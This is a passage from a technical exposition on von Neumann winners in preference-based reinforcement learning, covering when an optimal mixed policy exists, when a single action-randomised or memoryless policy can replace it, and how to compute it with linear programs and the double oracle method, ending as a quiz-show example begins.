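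The formula also applies to the three groups of raters whose rankings form a cycle. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the margins were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the optimal mixture gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. More raters rank B first than C, but B gets less weight, so the weights are not the shares of first choices.

In the example by Xu and colleagues, where each trajectory has a hidden reward, the mixture's weights are 5/21 for π₀, 1/21 for π₁ and 15/21 for π₂. Its expected reward is about 0.26, compared with 0.3 for using only π₂, the policy with the highest expected reward. But no policy wins more comparisons against the mixture than it loses.

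### Uniqueness and the policies in the mixture

Two von Neumann winners always tie with each other, because neither can have a negative margin against the other. Any weighted average of them is also a von Neumann winner, because margins are linear in each mixture. A table of margins therefore has either one von Neumann winner or infinitely many, as Brandl (2016) points out in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

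Ties can produce infinitely many optimal mixtures. In the extreme case where two raters rank all responses in opposite orders, every margin is zero and every mixture is optimal. Duplicate policies have a similar effect. In the sequential dice game, the weight of 3/13 can be divided in any way between the two policies that always throw A without changing the probability of throwing each die.

Laffond, Laslier and LeBreton (1997) prove in *A theorem on symmetric two-player zero-sum games* that the winner is unique if all entries off the diagonal are odd integers. Multiplying the table by a positive number does not change the winners, so the theorem also covers tables of fractions that can be scaled to odd integers. For example, multiplying the dice margins by 18 gives 7, 3 and 3. The theorem also covers any odd number of raters who each rank the responses without ties. Multiplying a margin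 by the number of raters gives the votes for one response minus the votes for the other, and this difference is odd when the number of raters is odd. If the number of raters is even, adding or removing one therefore guarantees a unique winning mixture of responses.

Brandl also shows that the winner is unique with probability 1 if the table is drawn from a continuous distribution, since exact ties then have probability 0. This result doesn't apply directly to policies in a decision process because duplicate policies are common.

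#### Which policies get a positive weight

If a policy loses to some von Neumann winner, no von Neumann winner gives it positive weight, since every winner ties with all the policies in any winner. Brandl uses the converse, a theorem by T. E. S. Raghavan, which states that if a policy ties with every von Neumann winner, at least one of them gives it positive weight. When there is only one winner, it therefore gives positive weight to exactly the policies that tie with it.

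A von Neumann winner also excludes clearly inferior policies. Suppose every policy in some group beats every policy outside it, and let v be a von Neumann winner for the group alone. Any mixture that puts weight on policies outside the group loses to v, because its part inside the group can at best tie with v and its part outside loses. An optimal mixture can therefore contain only policies from the group. A Condorcet winner is the special case of a group with one member.

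Mixing is not always necessary. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* gives another condition that guarantees a deterministic optimum. The condition holds if the policies can be ordered so that, against any fixed opponent, the margin rises up to some point in the order and then falls. Driving speeds might meet this condition if going faster helps up to a point and then hurts.

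When the von Neumann winner is unique, Brandl proves that it always mixes an odd number of policies. Suppose instead that it mixed two. Each would tie with the mixture, so they would tie with each other. If the mixture had a positive margin against every policy outside it, shifting a little weight between the two would create no negative margin, so the winner would not be unique. If the mixture tied with some outside policy, Raghavan's theorem would provide another winner that includes that policy. The proof for larger even numbers uses the fact that a skew-symmetric table with an odd number of rows has a determinant of zero.

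This result depends on the symmetry of the game. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The game is zero-sum but not symmetric, and each player's only optimal strategy is a mixture of heads and tails.

Brandl also calculates how many policies to expect in the mixture when the table is random. The calculation assumes that the optimal mixture is unique with probability 1, and that reversing all the margins between any group of policies and the rest leaves the distribution of tables unchanged. With n policies, each set containing an odd number of them then has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the set that gets positive weight. With ten policies, the mixture contains five on average, and the chance that one policy alone is optimal is 10/512, or about 2%.

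Real policies differ in quality, so this model probably overstates how many of them an optimal mixture needs. Gilbert's optimal mixture for a simple model of the Spanish quiz show contains only three policies. In all three, the contestant removes two of the four answers on the fourth question and calls a friend on the fifth. The policies differ in when the contestant asks the audience for help and when they leave with the money:

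| Probability | Ask the audience | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | Question 5 | Question 8 |
| 0.39 | Question 8 | Question 9 |
| 0.07 | Question 7 | Question 8 |

### Why finitely many policies are enough

The proof needs a finite table. A decision process with finitely many states, actions and time steps has finitely many possible histories, and a deterministic policy picks one of finitely many actions after each. So there are finitely many deterministic policies, even if they can depend on the entire past. The theorem holds for a finite table of any size. Dudík and colleagues use the same approach for their one-step problem, treating every policy as a single option in a huge table.

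Action-randomised policies don't need columns of their own, even though there are infinitely many of them. Finding a best response to a fixed mixture is an ordinary reward problem, so some best response is always deterministic. Therefore, if no deterministic policy beats the mixture, no action-randomised policy can either. Gilbert and colleagues use this argument to reduce the game over all policies to a finite one. When the comparison depends only on the final state, they can also ignore policies that depend on the past.

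### Infinitely many policies

An optimal mixture may not exist when there are infinitely many deterministic policies. The standard counterexample is a game in which two players each name a positive integer and the larger one wins. A task without a time limit can have the same structure, for example when an agent can wait any finite number of steps before stopping, and a rater always prefers the longer wait but ranks never stopping last.

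The probabilities in any mixture of these policies add up to 1, so there is some number N such that the agent waits longer than N steps and then stops with a probability below 1%. The policy "wait N + 1 steps" therefore beats the mixture at least 99% of the time, a margin of at least 0.98. The same argument works for any percentage above zero, so some policy beats the mixture by a margin arbitrarily close to 1. The minimax equality also fails, because a player who announces first can guarantee nothing better than −1, while a player who goes second can get arbitrarily close to 1.

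A time limit restores the guarantee, but the optimal policy depends entirely on the limit. If the agent can wait at most 1,000 steps, "wait 1,000 steps" is a Condorcet winner. If it can wait at most 2,000, the winner is "wait 2,000 steps".

A more general solution is to require the set of policies to be compact and the margin to be continuous. Compactness means, roughly, that every infinite sequence of policies in the set repeatedly gets arbitrarily close to some policy in the set. Continuity means that a small change in either policy changes the margin only slightly. The set of policies that eventually stop is not compact, because longer and longer waits do not approach any policy in it. Adding "never stop" gives these waits a limit, but then continuity fails, because every wait longer than five steps beats "wait 5 steps" while "never stop" loses to it.

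Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that the two conditions together guarantee an equilibrium in mixed strategies. For a table of margins, this follows from the finite theorem. We can choose finitely many policies so that replacing any policy in the full set with one of them changes every margin by less than 0.01. The finite theorem gives a mixture that none of the chosen policies beats, so no policy in the full set can beat it by more than 0.01. Repeating this with ever smaller tolerances gives a sequence of mixtures, and compactness ensures that a subsequence converges to a mixture with zero exploitability. The result covers, for example, a car whose steering angle can take any value in a fixed range, provided that a tiny change in angle changes the chances of winning only slightly.

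Swamy and colleagues rely on a related result published by Maurice Sion in 1958. It extends the minimax theorem to convex sets of choices, at least one of them compact, and to payoffs that need not be linear. Swamy and colleagues assume that their class of policies is convex and compact, and prove that both players can use the same optimal mixture.

Tasks that never end can satisfy these conditions too. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure. With finitely many state-action pairs, a closed set of occupancy measures is compact, and the margin is linear in each policy's measure. They prove that an optimal policy exists if every policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. Waiting forever causes no problem here because policies are compared by long-run averages, not stopping times.

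### Comparisons that are not linear

The proof uses linearity twice, to show that G is convex and to rewrite the weighted sum of margins as the margin against a mixed policy. Some reasonable ways of comparing policies are not linear.

The median outcome of a mixed policy is not linear in the mixture weights. Suppose one policy always earns 0 and another always earns 1. A mixture that picks the second policy 49% of the time has a median of 0, and one that picks it 51% of the time has a median of 1, so the median jumps instead of rising steadily with the weight. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2017) optimises policies for quantiles, which include the median. The minimax proof does not apply to medians, but an optimal policy still exists if there are finitely many possible outcomes, because there are then finitely many possible medians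 and some policy has the highest one.

In other cases, losing linearity means losing the optimal policy as well. Consider again the person who compares three routes to work by speed, comfort and price. Give each route 2 points for being best on a feature, 1 for being second and 0 for being last:

| | Speed | Comfort | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Route B** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
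| **Route C** | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the person compares one route drawn from each mixture, the margins are linear, and the optimal mixture picks each route a third of the time. If the person instead compares the mixtures' average scores on each feature and prefers the mixture that is better on at least two of the three, every mixture can be beaten. Moving a little weight from A to C improves comfort and price, moving it from B to A improves speed and price, and moving it from C to B improves speed and comfort. Every mixture gives some weight to at least one route, so at least one of these changes is always possible. No optimal mixture exists in this case, even though there are only three routes and the comparison is still skew-symmetric.

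*MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data* (2025) discusses the same condition in a model of elections, where two sides choose probability distributions over candidates and a set of rules determines the nominees. The minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium if the chance of each nominee is linear in a side's mixing weights, but not otherwise.

The paper also restricts each side to distributions with a simple structure. This can remove the equilibrium even when the payoff is linear, because the restricted set is generally not convex, so the average of two permitted distributions may not be permitted. A designer who only allows memoryless policies faces a similar risk, because averaging two of them can produce behaviour that no memoryless policy reproduces.

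## Randomising over whole policies or over actions

A von Neumann winner is a mixed policy, but most reinforcement learning algorithms train a single action-randomised policy. Whether that policy can replace the mixture depends on its memory and on what the rater compares.

In the sequential dice game, randomising over whole policies and randomising over actions are interchangeable. The player described earlier throws A with probability 3/13, and otherwise throws B with probability 3/10 or C with probability 7/10. The overall probability is therefore 10/13 × 3/10 = 3/13 for B and 10/13 × 7/10 = 7/13 for C, the same as in the optimal mixture. Gilbert and colleagues point out that this makes the action-randomised policy optimal too.

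The numbers 3/10 and 7/10 come from updating the mixture's weights. An agent that follows the mixed policy and reaches the second state can't have drawn "always A". The two remaining policies have weights 3/13 and 7/13, a ratio of 3 to 7.

Averaging the policies without this update gives the wrong result. Suppose the policy that always throws A specifies B for the second state, which it never reaches. Averaging the three policies' actions there with the original weights gives B probability 6/13 and C probability 7/13. The player then throws B 36% of the time instead of 23%, and an opponent who always throws A has a margin of about 0.07.

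### An example where memoryless policies fail

Suppose an agent acts twice and chooses L or R each time. The state at the second step is the same whichever action came first. There are four possible trajectories, and the rater's preferences between them are certain:

| | LL | RR | LR | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LL** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **RR** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **LR** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **RL** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

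LL beats RR, RR beats LR, LR beats LL, and all three beat RL. The mixture that picks LL, RR and LR with probability 1/3 each ties with those three and beats RL, so it is a von Neumann winner. It is the only one, because an optimal mixture can't include RL, and the three margins in the cycle are equal, so the three weights must be equal too.

A memoryless policy can use the time step but not the first action. Let p be its probability of choosing L first and q its probability of choosing L second. It produces LL with probability pq, LR with p(1 − q), RL with (1 − p)q and RR with (1 − p)(1 − q). Its margins against the three good trajectories are:

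- against LL: 2p − pq − 1
- against RR: 3pq − p − q
- against LR: 1 − p − 2q + pq

These add up to −3q(1 − p), which is −3 times the probability of RL. If the policy is unbeaten, none of the margins is negative, so their sum can't be negative, which requires q = 0 or p = 1. If q = 0, the margins against LL and RR are 2p − 1 and −p, and at least one of them is negative. If p = 1, the margins against RR and LR are 2q − 1 and −q, and at least one of them is negative. So no memoryless policy is unbeaten.

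The optimal mixture sometimes starts with R and sometimes ends with L, but never does both in the same episode. A policy that makes the two choices independently will sometimes do both.

#### The best a memoryless policy can do

The best memoryless policy is the one whose lowest margin is as high as possible. We can rule out any p of 1/3 or less, because the margin against LL is then at most 2p − 1, which is −1/3 or lower. For larger p, raising q improves the margin against RR and worsens the margin against LR. For each p, the lower of these two margins is therefore highest when they are equal, which happens at q = 1/(1 + 2p). Both margins are then

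(3p − 1)/(1 + 2p) − p

The derivative with respect to p is 5/(1 + 2p)² − 1. It is zero when 1 + 2p = √5, so p = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 and q = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. The margin at this point is 2 − √5, or about −0.236. The margin against LL is higher, about −0.04, so it does not lower the guarantee.

| Policy | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Any deterministic policy | 1 |
| Memoryless, L with 2/3 first and 1/3 second | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
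| Best memoryless policy | √5 − 2 ≈ 0.24 |
| LL, RR and LR with 1/3 each | 0 |

The policy in the second row takes L as often at each step as the optimal mixture does, but it produces RL one time in nine. Even the best memoryless policy loses about 62% of comparisons with an opponent who always plays RR, if ties count as half a win.

The minimax equality also fails if both players must use memoryless policies. The player who announces a policy first can guarantee only −0.236, while the second player can always get at least 0.236. The restriction doesn't hurt the second player, because some best response is a single trajectory and a memoryless policy can produce any of the four trajectories.

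#### Three ways to restore the optimum

The first solution is to let the policy depend on history. The policy chooses L first with probability 2/3. After L, it chooses L or R with equal probability, and after R, it always chooses R. This gives LL, LR and RR a probability of 1/3 each and never produces RL.

A designer can also add the first action to the state. The same policy is then memoryless, because the current state contains all the history the policy uses.

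The third solution is to draw a whole policy in advance. "L then L", "R then R" and "L then R" are all memoryless, since each chooses actions using only the time step. The agent has to remember which policy it drew, but not its past actions. The draw coordinates the two actions as memory of the first action would.

### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists call a mixed policy a mixed strategy and an action-randomised policy a behaviour strategy. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 when a behaviour strategy can replace a mixed strategy. In *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, Foo and Schipper (2025) state the result that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they give the same probability of reaching each point in the game.

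Perfect recall means the rules let players remember everything they knew at earlier moves and every choice they made. A card player who can't see the opponent's hand lacks perfect information, but still has perfect recall if they remember their own cards and bids.

An agent with a history-dependent policy has perfect recall, so it can reproduce any mixture of policies by randomising over actions. The memoryless agent in the two-step task lacks perfect recall because it forgets its first action. Foo and Schipper note that most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient. The converse, which is useful for designers to know, is that without perfect recall some mixture has no action-randomised equivalent. But that mixture may not be optimal. For example, if LL beat every other trajectory in the two-step task, the memoryless agent could always choose L.

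To build the equivalent policy, let the mixture draw policy πᵢ with probability αᵢ, and let ρᵢ(h) be the probability that πᵢ produces the history h. After h, the new policy takes action a with probability

π(a | h) = Σ αᵢ ρᵢ(h) πᵢ(a | h) / Σ αᵢ ρᵢ(h)

The formula uses Bayes' rule to weight each policy by the probability that the agent drew it, given the history. If all the πᵢ are deterministic, the designer only has to discard every policy that would have acted differently at some earlier point and keep the relative weights of the rest. In the two-step task, a first action of L rules out RR and leaves LL and LR with equal weights. The remaining policies choose the same actions throughout the history, so the transition probabilities scale their weights equally and the designer does not need to know them.

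#### From actions to whole policies

A policy that randomises over actions can usually also be converted into one that randomises over whole policies. The agent can make all its random draws in advance, one for each situation that might arise, and the results specify a deterministic policy. The probability of drawing a given deterministic policy is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

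This fails if the agent can return to the same situation without noticing. Suppose the agent in the two-step task can't tell the first step from the second. It then has only two deterministic policies, "always L" and "always R", and no mixture of them produces LR. But an agent that tosses a fair coin at each step produces LR a quarter of the time. Each kind of randomising can therefore produce behaviour that the other can't, depending on what the agent forgets.

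Tasks that never end cause a related problem. In *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, Main and Randour (2022) consider an agent that tosses a coin in every round forever. The coin can produce infinitely many sequences of actions, so an equivalent mixture needs infinitely many deterministic policies, infinitely many of which need unlimited memory. Main and Randour therefore study agents with a finite set of memory states. These agents can randomise their initial memory state, their actions, or their memory updates. Randomising only the initial state corresponds to a mixed policy, and randomising only the actions corresponds to an action-randomised policy.

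Main and Randour find that, with finite memory, action-randomised policies can do strictly more than mixed ones. This does not contradict the two-step example, because they allow any finite number of memory states. The action-randomised policy may therefore use more memory than the policies it replaces, whereas the agent in the example cannot add memory. Randomising both the initial memory state and the actions is more powerful than randomising either alone. Agents that also randomise their memory updates are the most powerful, and they remain so if they stop randomising either the initial memory state or the actions, but not both.

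A task with a fixed number of steps avoids infinite mixtures, but the mixture can still be large. Twenty coin tosses, for example, can produce about a million different sequences. Gilbert and colleagues warn that storing every policy in an optimal mixture may take too much time and memory, whereas an action-randomised policy is a single object.

### When memoryless policies are enough

A policy that depends on the full history can be impractical, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. But the policy only has to reproduce the probabilities that affect the rater's preferences, which may not include the probability of every trajectory.

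Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, consider tasks in which the rater compares only the final states. They prove that for any two memoryless policies π₁ and π₂ and any weight c between 0 and 1, there is a memoryless policy that reaches every state with probability

ρ(x) = cρ₁(x) + (1 − c)ρ₂(x)

where ρ₁(x) and ρ₂(x) are the probabilities that π₁ and π₂ reach x. Each state belongs to one time step, so the policy knows how far the episode has progressed. It takes action a in state x with probability

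π(a | x) = [cρ₁(x)π₁(a | x) + (1 − c)ρ₂(x)π₂(a | x)] / [cρ₁(x) + (1 − c)ρ₂(x)]

This is the earlier formula with states in place of histories. The proof is by induction on the time step. All the policies start in the same state, so the claim is true at the first step. If it is true at some step, the probability of reaching a state y at the next step is the sum of ρ(x)π(a | x)P(y | x, a) over all states x and actions a, where P is the transition probability. The factor ρ(x) cancels the denominator of π(a | x), so the sum equals c times the probability that π₁ reaches y plus 1 − c times the probability that π₂ does.

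The new policy reaches each final state as often as the mixture does, so it has the same margin against every opponent. The same argument works for larger mixtures, because one can combine the policies two at a time.

This does not conflict with the two-step task, where no memoryless policy is unbeaten, because the rater there compares whole trajectories. Comparisons of final states could express the same preferences only if each final state recorded both actions. The state at the second step would then have to record the first action, and with this information a memoryless policy is optimal. The result therefore requires the state to keep whatever the rater will later use. For dialogues, Lang and colleagues define the state as the whole conversation so far, so a memoryless policy still has access to all of it.

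The weights are harder to calculate for states than for histories. Two policies may reach the same state by different routes, so how likely each is to reach it depends on the transition probabilities. A designer who doesn't know these can estimate the weights by running both policies and counting how often each one reaches the state.

#### When an action-randomised policy is better than the mixture

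Lang and colleagues use this result to prove that an unbeaten policy exists even when each player incurs a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. Such penalties are common in language model training, where the reference is usually the model before fine-tuning. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A player's payoff is the preference for their policy over the opponent's, minus their own penalty, plus the opponent's penalty.

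The penalty is not linear in the mixing weights, so the usual proof does not apply directly. Lang and colleagues show that the combined policy's payoff against any opponent is at least the weighted average of the payoffs of π₁ and π₂. The preference part equals the weighted average because the combined policy reaches each final state with the same probability as the mixture of π₁ and π₂. The penalty is no larger than the weighted average penalty because KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence of an averaged distribution from the reference is at most the average of the individual divergences.

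For example, suppose the agent makes one choice and the reference policy picks L or R with equal probability. "Always L" and "always R" each have a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the reference. If the agent draws one of these two policies at random and is penalised for the one it drew, the penalty is always for a divergence of log 2. If the agent instead uses a single policy that picks L or R with equal probability, it behaves in the same way but matches the reference exactly, so the penalty is zero.

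Mathematicians call this property "concave-like". It requires that, for any weighted average of two policies' results, a single policy in the set does at least as well against every opponent. Ordinary concavity is stricter because it requires this of the particular policy whose action probabilities are the weighted average of the original two policies' probabilities. Together with the corresponding property for the opponent, the concave-like property is sufficient for a version of Sion's minimax theorem, and by symmetry no policy beats the resulting optimum.

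### Can every mixture become a single policy?

Swamy and colleagues claim that one never needs to maintain a distribution over policies, because any such distribution can be collapsed into a single policy of equal quality. They define the new policy by averaging the probabilities of whole trajectories:

p̃(ξ) = Σ p(π) p(ξ | π)

where p(π) is the weight of policy π and p(ξ | π) is the probability that it produces trajectory ξ. They justify this step by assuming that the class of policies is convex. However, they also define the class as a set of rules that map the current state to action probabilities, and for such rules convexity can mean two different things.

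One meaning is that averaging the action probabilities of two policies gives another policy in the class. The class of all memoryless policies satisfies this condition. In the two-step task, these policies correspond to all pairs (p, q) with p and q between 0 and 1. The pairs form a square, which is convex and compact.

The collapse requires the other meaning, that averaging the trajectory probabilities gives a distribution some policy in the class can produce. The memoryless policies in the two-step task fail this condition. Averaging the trajectory probabilities of "always L" and "always R" equally gives LL and RR probability 1/2 each, whereas averaging their action probabilities gives p = q = 1/2, which gives each of the four trajectories probability 1/4.

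By Kuhn's theorem, the claim is true for the class of all history-dependent policies. It is also true for memoryless policies if the state records everything that has happened. A language model that writes one token at a time usually meets this condition, because it chooses each token based on the prompt and all the tokens so far. In principle, sampling from a single model can therefore reproduce any mixture.

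The theoretical version of the algorithm by Swamy and colleagues avoids the problem by learning separate action probabilities for every history and returning a mixture of the policies from all rounds of training. The version they use in experiments trains memoryless policies instead. Colaço Carr and colleagues criticise this replacement as unjustified, and the two-step task shows that it can lose the guarantee.

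It is less clear how much performance is lost in practice by using memoryless policies. In one experiment, Swamy and colleagues gave simulated robots the task of earning as much reward as possible while keeping the reward in the last quarter of the episode below a limit. The best behaviour changes late in the episode, yet memoryless policies trained with their algorithm learned to earn most of their reward early. Policies trained on a fitted reward often struggled to do so. Memoryless policies can therefore learn some behaviour that seems to need memory, perhaps because a robot's position and speed reveal something about its past. But the experiment did not include history-dependent policies, so it can't show how much better they would have done.

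### Tasks that continue indefinitely

A memoryless policy is stationary if it also ignores the time step, and so uses the same action probabilities whenever it visits a state. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that stationary policies are sufficient when the rater compares single state-action pairs, weighted by their long-run frequencies.

Their theorem applies to unichain processes, in which every stationary deterministic policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts. In such a process, some stationary action-randomised policy is unbeaten, even by policies that use the full history, provided those policies have well-defined long-run averages. An algorithm therefore needs to search only the stationary policies, which allows the efficient linear program described in the next section.

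The margin between two policies depends only on their occupancy measures, and the minimax theorem guarantees an optimal measure x. In a unichain process, stationary policies can produce every occupancy measure that history-dependent policies can. In particular, the policy

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, a')

produces x, where the sum runs over all actions a' in state s. If the policy never visits s in the long run, its action there can be anything.

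As an example, consider a delivery robot at its base. "Wait" keeps it there, and "deliver" takes it to a customer, from whom it returns on the next step. A robot that always waits spends all its time at the base. One that always delivers spends half its time there. If the robot draws one of these policies with equal probability, the occupancy measure is the average of the two:

| State and action | Always wait | Always deliver | Equal mixture |
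|---|---|---|---|
| Base, wait | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Base, deliver | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Customer, return | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The mixture is at the base 3/4 of the time and chooses to deliver 1/4 of the time, so the equivalent stationary policy delivers from the base with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. "Always deliver" gets less weight at the base because it spends less time there. If the robot tossed a fair coin at the base instead, it would spend a third of its time with customers, which is too much.

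Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that a designer can find the equivalent policy by imitation. If the data contain state-action pairs in the proportions given by x, the policy that assigns the highest likelihood to the recorded actions has occupancy measure x. The designer doesn't need to calculate the weights separately, because each state appears in the data as often as the mixture visits it.

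The mixture and the stationary policy can produce the same frequencies but different behaviour. Under the mixture, the robot either waits forever or delivers on every visit to the base, whereas under the stationary policy it alternates irregularly between waiting and delivering. A rater who compares single moments sees no difference on average, but one who watches a whole week might strongly prefer the more predictable robot.

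#### Why the process must be unichain

Suppose an agent starts in room 1 of three rooms and can stay where it is or move to any other room. The rater prefers staying in room 1 to staying in room 2, room 2 to room 3, and room 3 to room 1, and prefers staying in any room to moving. If each preference has margin 1, then under the optimal mixture the agent picks one of the three rooms uniformly at random, goes there and stays forever.

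No stationary policy can match this. To spend time in other rooms, it must have some chance of leaving room 1, and because this chance never changes, it will eventually leave. It must then either abandon room 1 for good or keep moving back to it. Stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by moving rarely enough, but they can't reach it. The process is not unichain, because a policy that always stays never leaves the room it starts in.

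In this example, a policy needs only enough memory to distinguish the first step from later ones. It can then choose a room at the first step and stay there. Alternatively, a designer can make the process unichain by adding a small probability of returning to the starting state at every step, as Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest for problems of this kind. This changes the task slightly, but the theorem then applies.

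### Choosing where to randomise

The choice depends first on what the rater compares. A single action-randomised policy can replace the mixture if it has access to the following information:

| What the rater compares | What the policy needs to see |
|---|---|
| Single responses to the same prompt | The prompt |
| Final states after a fixed number of steps | The current state and time step |
| State-action pairs, weighted by long-run frequency | The current state, if the process is unichain |
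| Whole trajectories | The full history, or a state that records everything the rater uses |

If the policy can't see this information, it is safer to keep the mixture and draw a policy from it at the start of the episode.

The policy must also be flexible enough to use the information. For example, many robot controllers draw a steering angle from a bell-shaped distribution around a single value. If the optimal mixture passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, no such distribution can reproduce it, and averaging the two angles would steer the robot into the obstacle. This can happen even in a one-step task, where memory is irrelevant. A designer who replaces a mixture with a single policy should therefore train a best response to the new policy to check whether the new policy's exploitability is still close to zero.

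Randomising over actions has an advantage when the agent does not know all its options in advance. Foo and Schipper point out that players who are unaware of some actions at the start can't mix over all their strategies. For example, an agent that discovers a new tool halfway through a task can only then decide how often to use it.

#### How long each draw should last

If the agent draws whole policies, it should follow each one for the full length of the behaviour that the rater judges as a unit. When raters compare single responses to the same prompt, the agent can draw a new policy for every prompt. The margin between two policies is then an average over prompts, so it depends only on the probabilities of the responses to each prompt, and coordinating draws across prompts does not change it.

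When raters compare whole conversations, the assistant should make one draw per conversation. Suppose L and R in the two-step task stand for a formal and a casual reply. An assistant that makes a new draw for each reply, ignoring its earlier replies, will sometimes begin casually and then turn formal, which is the one combination that loses to all the others. If users judge the assistant on several conversations together, it should make one draw per user.

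Keeping a random draw for longer than necessary leaves the average margin unchanged but distributes the results less evenly. If each user of the dice game permanently receives one die, drawn according to the optimal weights, and plays against an opponent who always throws A, the average margin across users is zero. But users with die B have a margin of −14/36 in every round, while those with die C have 6/36. Drawing a new die each round gives every user an expected margin of zero.

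A permanent draw is also easier to exploit. The guarantee assumes the opponent does not know the result of the draw. An opponent who works out over many rounds that a user has die B can switch to A and win by an average of 14/36 per round, even though nobody can beat the mixture.

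## Computing the mixture when the environment is known

A designer who knows the transition probabilities and the rater's margins can calculate an optimal mixture. The best method depends mainly on how many policies there are. The next section covers unknown environments.

### A small table of policies

When the table of margins is small enough to write down, a linear program gives the weights. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of some variables, subject to linear equations and inequalities. For policies π₁, …, πₙ with weights w₁, …, wₙ, the program is:

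maximise v, subject to

- Σᵢ wᵢM(πᵢ, πⱼ) ≥ v for every policy πⱼ
- Σᵢ wᵢ = 1
- wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

The first line of constraints keeps v from exceeding the mixture's lowest margin, so maximising v gives a maximin mixture. For the dice, with weights a, b and c, these constraints are

- against A: (−14b + 6c)/36 ≥ v
- against B: (14a − 6c)/36 ≥ v
- against C: (−6a + 6b)/36 ≥ v

and the solution is the familiar 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13, with v = 0. The best v is zero for every table of margins, because the game is symmetric. If the software returns another number, the table is not skew-symmetric, perhaps because someone typed a margin with the wrong sign.

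Gilbert notes that the simplex algorithm is usually fast on such programs but can take exponential time in the worst case. Interior-point methods are often slower in practice but always run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

This computation is difficult because its input is the whole table. With |A| actions, each extra state multiplies the number of deterministic policies by at least |A|. The earlier task with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion policies, so its table would have about 10²⁴ entries. Larger problems need a method that doesn't require writing out the table.

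### Best responses by ordinary planning

A designer can find a best response without comparing policies one by one, by solving an ordinary reward problem like the one used earlier to test die C. The opponent can also be a mixture. Suppose the rater compares final outcomes. Let p(x) be the probability that policy π ends in outcome x, and q(y) the probability that the opponent's mixture μ ends in outcome y. Then

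M(π, μ) = Σₓ p(x)V(x), where V(x) = Σ_y q(y)M(x, y)

The expected margin V(x) of outcome x against the opponent's outcome does not depend on π, so it can serve as the reward for ending in x. The agent's expected reward is then its margin against μ.

Backward induction solves such a problem. It finds the best action in each state at the last time step, then uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Its running time depends on the number of states, actions and time steps, not on the number of policies.

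If the opponent in the dice game always throws B, the rewards for rolling 1 to 6 are −1, −1, −1/6, 2/3, 2/3 and 5/6. In the second state, B has an expected reward of 0 and C has −1/6, so the agent should throw B there, and reaching that state is worth 0. In the starting state, throwing A has an expected reward of 14/36, which is better than 0, so the best response is to throw A.

The state must contain everything that affects the outcome. Gilbert gives an example in which an agent has either 2 or 5 points, with equal probability, when it chooses between two actions. The first adds 7 points with probability 0.6 and 4 points otherwise. The second adds 9 points or nothing, with equal probability. The rater cares only whether the total reaches 11. Always taking the first action succeeds 30% of the time, and always taking the second succeeds 50%. An agent that takes the first action with 5 points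 and the second with 2 succeeds 55% of the time, but it can do this only if the state includes its points so far.

Adding a running total can make the problem much larger. If there are T steps and each reward is a whole number between −U and U, the total can take up to 2TU + 1 values, and each state may need one copy per value.

### The double oracle method

In 2015, Gilbert and colleagues used best responses to build an optimal mixture from a small pool of policies. They adapted the double oracle algorithm, in which an "oracle" is a procedure that returns a best response. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, had introduced it in 2003, with the example of a robot that plans a path while an adversary decides where to place sensors. The original algorithm keeps a pool of options for each player. A table of margins describes a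 symmetric game, so one pool and one oracle are enough:

1. Put any deterministic policy in the pool.
2. Calculate the margins between the policies in the pool, and solve the small linear program for an optimal mixture of them.
3. Find a best response to this mixture among all policies, using backward induction.
4. If the best response has a positive margin, add it to the pool and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

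Starting from die B alone, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Pool | Optimal mixture of the pool | Best response | Its margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | A | 14/36 |
| 2 | A, B | A | C | 6/36 |
| 3 | A, B, C | A 3/13, B 3/13, C 7/13 | any die | 0 |

In the last round, the rewards for rolling 1 to 6 are −25/26, −17/26, −5/26, 5/26, 17/26 and 25/26. Every die then has an expected reward of zero, so the method stops.

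Die B has no weight in round 2 but returns in round 3. If the method deleted policies from the pool when their weight fell to zero, it would never finish in this game. It would replace B with A, A with C, C with B, and so on.

The stopping rule is reliable because the best response is chosen from all policies, not just those in the pool. If the best response gains nothing against the mixture, the mixture has zero exploitability and is a von Neumann winner. If it gains something, it can't already be in the pool, because no policy in the pool beats the pool's optimal mixture. Each round except the last therefore adds a new policy, and since there are finitely many policies, the method must stop. In the worst case the pool could grow very large, and in some sequential games the double oracle algorithm needs exponentially many rounds. The method is useful because it often stops much earlier.

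#### The television quiz

Gilbert's thesis reports how the method performed on the Spanish version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* The contestant faces up to 15 questions, can leave with the money won so far before any question, and can use each of three lifelines once. A contestant who answers wrongly keeps only the amount guaranteed after question 5 or question 10.

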